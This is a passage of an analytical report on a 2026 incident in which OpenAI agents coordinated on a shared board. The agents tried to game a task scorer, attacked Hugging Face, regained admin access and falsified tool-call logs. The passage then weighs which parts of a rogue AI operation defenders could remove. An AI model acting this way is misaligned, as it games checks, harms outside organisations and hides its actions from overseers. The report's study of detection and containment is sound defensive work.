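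Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity partly to the loss of so many agents and partly to the attack's failure to produce anything useful about the scorer. Agents may leave a project they see no benefit in, even if it still has a coordinator. The AI analysis identified the eleven coordinators only after the event. Nobody knows whether a defender could have picked them out on July 11, when some had been coordinators for only a few hours.

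### How far the METR findings can be trusted

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and at first saw only part of the network. On their second visit they had roughly 285 transcripts, which contained about 30% of the agents' activity. They also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until the third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name. A ranking of coordinators based on the early data might have left out PHASEONE, one of the most important.

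The final data are much more complete. Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to the agent that probably wrote them. Agents also communicated elsewhere, but the investigators think they sent only a small minority of their messages there. Missing members are therefore a much smaller problem than in the Mafia networks.

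The greater weakness is the analysis. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote over a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but often had to trust the results.

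They were also concerned that the AI analysis might exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. This matters for the sections about coordinators, because an AI that reads an assignment in a message may assume that someone carried it out. They found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the ranking of coordinators, because many of the counts can be checked with simple searches.

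The investigators had to reconstruct the time of each action. In a test, their median error was 12 seconds, but errors could reach hours where an agent's transcript had few timestamps. These errors matter little for the mass stop but more for deciding which of two agents had an idea first.

OpenAI could also remove material from the METR report before publication. It withheld the exact size of the agents' budgets, so outsiders can't check whether coordinators were simply the agents with the most time left. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their decisions about the text.

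### Reports since October 2026

Later reports suggest that the July incident was part of a wider pattern, but they do not identify any more coordinators. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) describes an investigation by the firm Asymmetric Security, published on October 1. The firm reported that OpenAI's agents had probed 55 more websites, belonging to US government bodies and other organisations, between March and September. The agents in this investigation seem to have been collecting public health and other statistics, not working on ExploitGym, and there is no evidence that they were the agents from July. The investigation took only 48 hours and used public data, so it could not show who had directed whom inside OpenAI's systems.

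The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*, published in October, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a German-language website, to exchange ways of getting round restrictions. The article gives no date for these exchanges and does not link them to the July attack. If the report is correct, some agents could communicate through a site outside OpenAI's control, and the company could not have closed that channel by disabling repositories in Artifactory.

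## Which parts of a distributed rogue AI operation to remove

OpenAI ended the July operation by shutting down everything it could find, including the tests, the model and the message areas. A defender can't always do that, because some agents may run on other people's machines and a full shutdown may harm uninvolved people. In those cases the defender has to decide what to remove first, as police do when they can arrest only a few members of a drug ring.

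### Inside a developer's systems or outside them

A distributed rogue AI operation consists of many AI agents working together without authorization, possibly inside a developer's own systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that the agents these companies used internally plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers February 16 to March 16, so the assessment ended almost four months before the July attack on Hugging Face. That operation came close to being a rogue deployment, although OpenAI had launched the agents itself.

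The operation could also run on outside machines, using copied weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). METR published a threat model of this "rogue replication" in 2024. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the US government could do once copies have spread worldwide.

An escaped system should be easiest to stop early. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on machines that people can identify. By contrast, a swarm of agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and home devices is hard to eradicate, even if each agent is only modestly capable.

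*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts loss of control events by severity. Choosing which parts of an operation to remove matters most in the middle category, "bounded" loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain.

### Seven possible targets

The table compares seven things a defender could remove. Two of the replacement times come from July, and the rest are rough judgements. The last column shows who has practical control, since legal powers differ between countries.

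| Target | Time to replace | Visibility | Side effects | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinators | Minutes to hours | Good if the defender can read the agents' messages | Few | Developer, or whoever runs the machine |
| Brokers between subgroups | Minutes, once another agent can reach both subgroups | Good only if the defender can read both subgroups' messages | Few | Developer, or whoever runs the machine |
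| Communication channel | Under a day in July | Good on the developer's systems, poor on public sites | Other users lose the service, and the defender can no longer watch | Owner of the service |
| Credentials | About a day in July, for the first working login | Good for known logins only | Legitimate users may lose access | Organisation that issued them |
| Computing power | Hours to months, depending on money and supply | Good in data centres, poor on hacked home devices | Other work on the machines stops | Developer, cloud company or owner; governments for wider shutdowns |
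| Model copies | Minutes if another copy survives | Poor outside the developer's systems | Few, if the copy is unauthorized | Whoever controls the machine |
| Launcher of new agents | Hours, or never if the defender controls it | Good for a developer's own tests, poor for a hidden program | Legitimate tests stop | Developer, or whoever controls the machine |

Brokers are worth targeting only if subgroups have separate channels. Suppose two groups of agents each use their own message board, and one agent reads both. That agent is in the same position as X in the network of nine, and stopping it separates the groups. But if it has posted the second board's address on the first, any agent that reads the address can take its place, so the defender would have to remove the address too.

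Credentials are a better target than they look. The agents needed about a day to find their first working login, and revoking their access ended the attack on Hugging Face. But this protected only that one victim and did not stop the operation.

The launcher may be the most neglected target. An operation with no running agents may still recover if its launcher survives. In July the launcher was OpenAI's own testing system, which kept supplying agents that had the same kind of impossible task. In an outside operation it could be a program that rents a server, loads the model and gives it a first instruction. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights across a network of home devices and leaves behind a program that reads the news. When the news suggests that the authorities are relaxing their controls, the program reassembles the model and starts it with a prompt the AI wrote before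 its capture. Running a model this way would be very slow, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges, and the AI would first need access to all those devices.

For this reason, Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops the agents from acting, from neutralization, which removes the threat before anyone lifts the controls. OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory on July 6 was containment at best, because the agents soon had a new board.

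### Targets beyond the developer's reach

Inside its own systems, a developer can act on all seven targets without asking anyone. Outside them, each machine or service has its own owner. Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of response, with higher levels of authority for more damaging measures:

- Class 0 affects at most one facility, for example by isolating particular systems.
- Class 1 shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network.
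- Class 2 shuts down power and other critical infrastructure, and accepts catastrophic harm in order to prevent something worse.

He expects few cases between the first two. If agents have spread beyond one data centre, they have probably spread to many.

Officials may also be slow to recognize that a rogue AI is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US security officials during a massive cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second half, set about a week later. Their preferred responses had depended heavily on whom they blamed, and the responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI were incompatible. Participants also noted that the government would depend on network owners for information about the agents, and that it had no ready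 plan to find, track and shut down compromised systems.

These exercises lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 participants each, so they are more useful for exposing missing plans than for predicting what a real government would do. Some governments have begun to prepare. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for providers of generative AI in September 2025.

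Vermeer examined whether the United States could act alone against an AI that had spread worldwide. One option is to cut off the AI's communications by shutting down the internet. The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the US. Shutting down all 13 servers would make most lookups fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired. But people need website names far more than AI agents do, since agents can use the numerical addresses directly.

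The physical network is harder to cut. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10–20 largest exchange points, where networks connect to one another, together with key groups of undersea cables, would disrupt most internet traffic. Similarly, when Albert, Jeong and Barabási simulated an attack on a map of the Internet, the network broke up after losing about 3% of its nodes. The real internet would probably not break up so easily, because large companies have private links that bypass the exchange points. A public map would miss these links, so a defender who relied on one would overestimate the damage, as police would if their files were missing ties.

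Vermeer also considered destroying the AI's computing power by detonating nuclear weapons in space, whose electromagnetic pulses can damage electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide. Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the agents, and people would then have to remove them without the internet.

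Another idea is to have AI tools delete the copies or use up the computing power they need. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful for neutralization than containment, and warns that they would probably need as much freedom as the AI they were targeting. Gruetzemacher was one of Vermeer's reviewers, so the two papers are not fully independent.

### Where the comparison with criminals breaks down

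The case for arresting hubs and brokers rests on the assumptions that they are hard to replace and that police can make only a few arrests. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for AI agents.

Copies of a model have the same skills, whereas a drug ring may have only one cook. If a model can coordinate, any copy of it should be able to, given the same notes, tools and time. In July, the founder's successor had the same task as the founder. Wijk and colleagues found that agents with identical tasks sometimes formed teams with their "exact duplicates".

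Contacts also transfer faster, as the founder's handover showed. If a coordinator's notes and keys are already on a shared board, a successor can take over even when the coordinator is no longer running.

A rogue AI operation may need only computing power to replace a lost agent. A trafficker has to find someone who is willing, competent and unlikely to talk to the police, but an AI operation with its own launcher can start another copy. It can also promote an agent that is already running and lose only the work that agent would have done. Computing power is the closest equivalent to the precursor chemicals that drug rings buy from outside, because agents cannot produce more of it by copying themselves.

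Arresting a second trafficker takes more detectives and more evidence, so police have good reason to choose their targets carefully. However, a developer that can stop one agent on its servers can usually stop all of them there with little extra work. The main drawback is that legitimate work stops too.

The similarity of the copies might also help defenders. In July, nearly all the agents already using the board quickly joined the Hugging Face attack. Agents that respond so similarly to an opportunity may share a weakness, so that a filter or message that stops one stops most of them, whereas members of a drug ring are more varied. This is conjecture, and agents that keep different notes may come to behave differently.

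### How long a coordinator's place stays empty

Replacement time matters so much because it limits what repeated removals can achieve. If a defender removes the coordinator once every T hours and a successor takes over after r hours, with r no larger than T, then

share of time without a coordinator = r / T

All the replacement and removal times below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Replacement takes | Defender removes the coordinator | Share of time without one |
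|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Once a year | 25% |
| 10 hours | Once a year | 0.1% |
| 10 hours | Once a week | 6% |
| 10 hours | Every 40 hours | 25% |
| 10 minutes | Every 40 minutes | 25% |

If a network takes three months to replace a trafficker, police could keep his role empty for a quarter of the time by arresting whoever holds it once a year. If an AI coordinator can be replaced in 10 hours, a defender would have to remove one every 40 hours, more than 200 times a year, to keep the role empty for the same share of the time.

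The defender also has to find each successor. If replacing a coordinator takes r hours and finding the successor takes another d hours, removals are at least r + d hours apart, and the coordinator's place is empty for at most r/(r + d) of the time. To keep it empty for a quarter of the time, d can be no more than three times r. Police would have 270 days to find the successor of a trafficker who is replaced in 90 days. A defender would have 30 hours to find the successor of an AI coordinator that is replaced in 10 hours, or 30 minutes if replacement takes 10 minutes.

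In the exercise by Smith and colleagues, officials took a week to learn that AI agents were behind the attack. If a defender needed a week to find each new coordinator, and the operation replaced each one in 10 hours, the role would be empty at most about 6% of the time. Finding a coordinator could take longer than a week, since the officials had learned only what kind of attacker they faced.

Even leaving a position empty may not stop much work. Suppose that removing the founder's successor would have stopped all the assignments it sent. If its position had been vacant 25% of the time, the operation would have lost about 5% of its assignments when the successor was sending 20% of them, and little more than 1% once its share had fallen to 5%. The actual loss could be smaller if others took over its work, or larger if they depended on its plans.

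Having several coordinators makes the defender's task harder. Suppose there are five, any one of them can do the others' work, and each position is empty a quarter of the time. If the vacancies are independent, all five positions are empty at once only about 0.1% of the time (0.25 to the fifth power). If the defender always removes all five together, and their replacements arrive together, all five positions are empty a quarter of the time. Timing therefore matters much more than the number of removals, as it did for the two hubs in the network of nine.

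### Experiments with failing and corrupted agents

Researchers usually run experiments on teams of AI agents to learn how to protect legitimate teams. A defender can use the same experiments to learn what would damage a rogue team.

*ResMAS* (2026) made agents fail at random and found that teams were much more resilient than single agents. Resilience increased with the number of agents and communication links, and also depended on the agents' prompts. This suggests that stopping agents at random would do little to disrupt a large operation whose members can all communicate, such as the one in July.

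But a network with hubs can survive random failures and still break up under a targeted attack. To find out whether agent teams have the same weakness, researchers would need to compare stopping influential agents with stopping random ones, a comparison the July incident did not provide. They should also vary whether the surviving agents can read the stopped agents' notes. If the notes matter more than the agents, the damage should be much greater when the survivors lose the notes too.

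Other work has studied corrupted agents, which resemble informants or undercover officers more than arrested members. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) compares traditional agents, which follow fixed rules, with agents that run on language models, using groups of seven in several network shapes. The language-model groups were more reliable even though six of their members were malicious, compared with two in the traditional groups. In a star-shaped group with six malicious members, the central agent is malicious unless it is the only honest one, so reliability may not depend on an honest centre.

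The result seems surprising because, in the classical theory, seven machines that cannot sign their messages can be sure of agreeing only if at most two are malicious. A possible explanation is that a language model can judge whether an answer makes sense instead of just counting votes. That judgment would work for problems an agent can check itself, but it would help much less with a claim such as "the logins have changed".

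*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) found that teams in which everyone communicates with everyone else agree quickly but are vulnerable to adversarial members. *ResMAS* found that more links made teams more resilient. The two findings are compatible because an extra link can help an agent when a colleague fails, but can also expose it to bad information when a colleague lies.

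Shared memory can spread that bad information even after its source has gone. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of agent security research, describes a progression from bad messages to bad agents to bad shared records, and notes that the damage is much harder to undo once memory and network structure are involved. A defender might therefore do more lasting harm to a rogue operation by corrupting its notes than by stopping the agents that wrote them.

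This both helped and hurt the July agents. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to generate the "flags", the pieces of data they had to submit as proof of success. They could have passed their tasks this way, according to Wijk and colleagues, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. The founder included this belief in the notes it gave its successor, and hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around a check that did not exist.

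A false belief on a shared board therefore misdirected the operation for longer than the loss of any coordinator seems to have. It also made the harm worse, because the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A defender who planted false information could keep agents busy but might not be able to control what they did next.

### When coordinators are worth stopping

The best argument for stopping coordinators is that they have some scarce resources, even if their skills are not scarce. One is their remaining budget, which limits how long an agent can keep working. The founder's successor had a larger budget than the founder and often made long-running agents into recruiters. These recruiters persuaded agents with little budget left to risk their own tasks by joining experiments. The operation seems to have valued long-running agents and treated those that were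 nearly finished as expendable.

Suppose only 20 of 1,000 agents have enough budget to work for another day, and the rest have three hours left. Stopping those 20 would force the remaining agents to change coordinators about eight times a day. If each handover lost 10% of what the previous coordinator knew, 43% of the original knowledge would be left after eight. These figures are invented too, and OpenAI withheld the real budgets.

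The second scarce resource is context, meaning everything an agent has seen and worked out during its run. Written notes preserve only part of it. A successor may know that a plan failed but not why, or may repeat a mistake that the notes omit. However, shared notes may outlast the context. Wijk and colleagues explain that when an agent's container (its isolated working environment) reset, the agent's memory returned to an earlier state, but its messages on the board remained.

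How much losing a coordinator would damage the work also depends on how much the coordination helped. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents reached milestones together that even very long-lived agents could not have reached alone. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and the investigators found it hard to tell how much coordination had helped or distracted the agents. Stopping a coordinator whose projects lead nowhere could free the other agents to do work that helps the operation more.

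Choosing which agents to remove would also be difficult. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified tool calls so that the record showed a different command or result from the real one. The cases Wijk and colleagues saw were small tests, but a coordinator that used the technique more widely could look unimportant in the logs. Messages on the board would be a useful check, since a coordinator has to communicate to hand out work.

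Coordinators are therefore a reasonable first target for a developer that has good records, few long-running agents and some reason not to stop the whole operation. The developer could stop all the leading coordinators at once, remove the notes and keys they had posted, and prevent new long-running agents from starting. Without the last two steps, another agent could take over as coordinator within hours.

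If the developer can stop everything, it would do better to close the launcher first, so that no new agents arrive during the shutdown, and then cut off computing power and credentials together. Staff should copy the message board before deleting it, because it may be the only record of which outside systems the agents reached. They also need to search for leftover keys and code, which later agents used to regain administrator access on July 19.

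Outside the developer's systems, targeting hubs becomes useful again, but the hubs are machines and services rather than agents. Suppose an operation has 600 agents on one rented cluster and 100 more on 50 hacked servers. One cloud company could stop the 600, while stopping the other 100 could require action by up to 50 server owners. But if one of the hacked servers holds the only complete copy of the weights and the program that launches new agents, the defender should not start with the cluster. Shutting it down first would warn the remaining agents, which could then copy both elsewhere before anyone reached that server.
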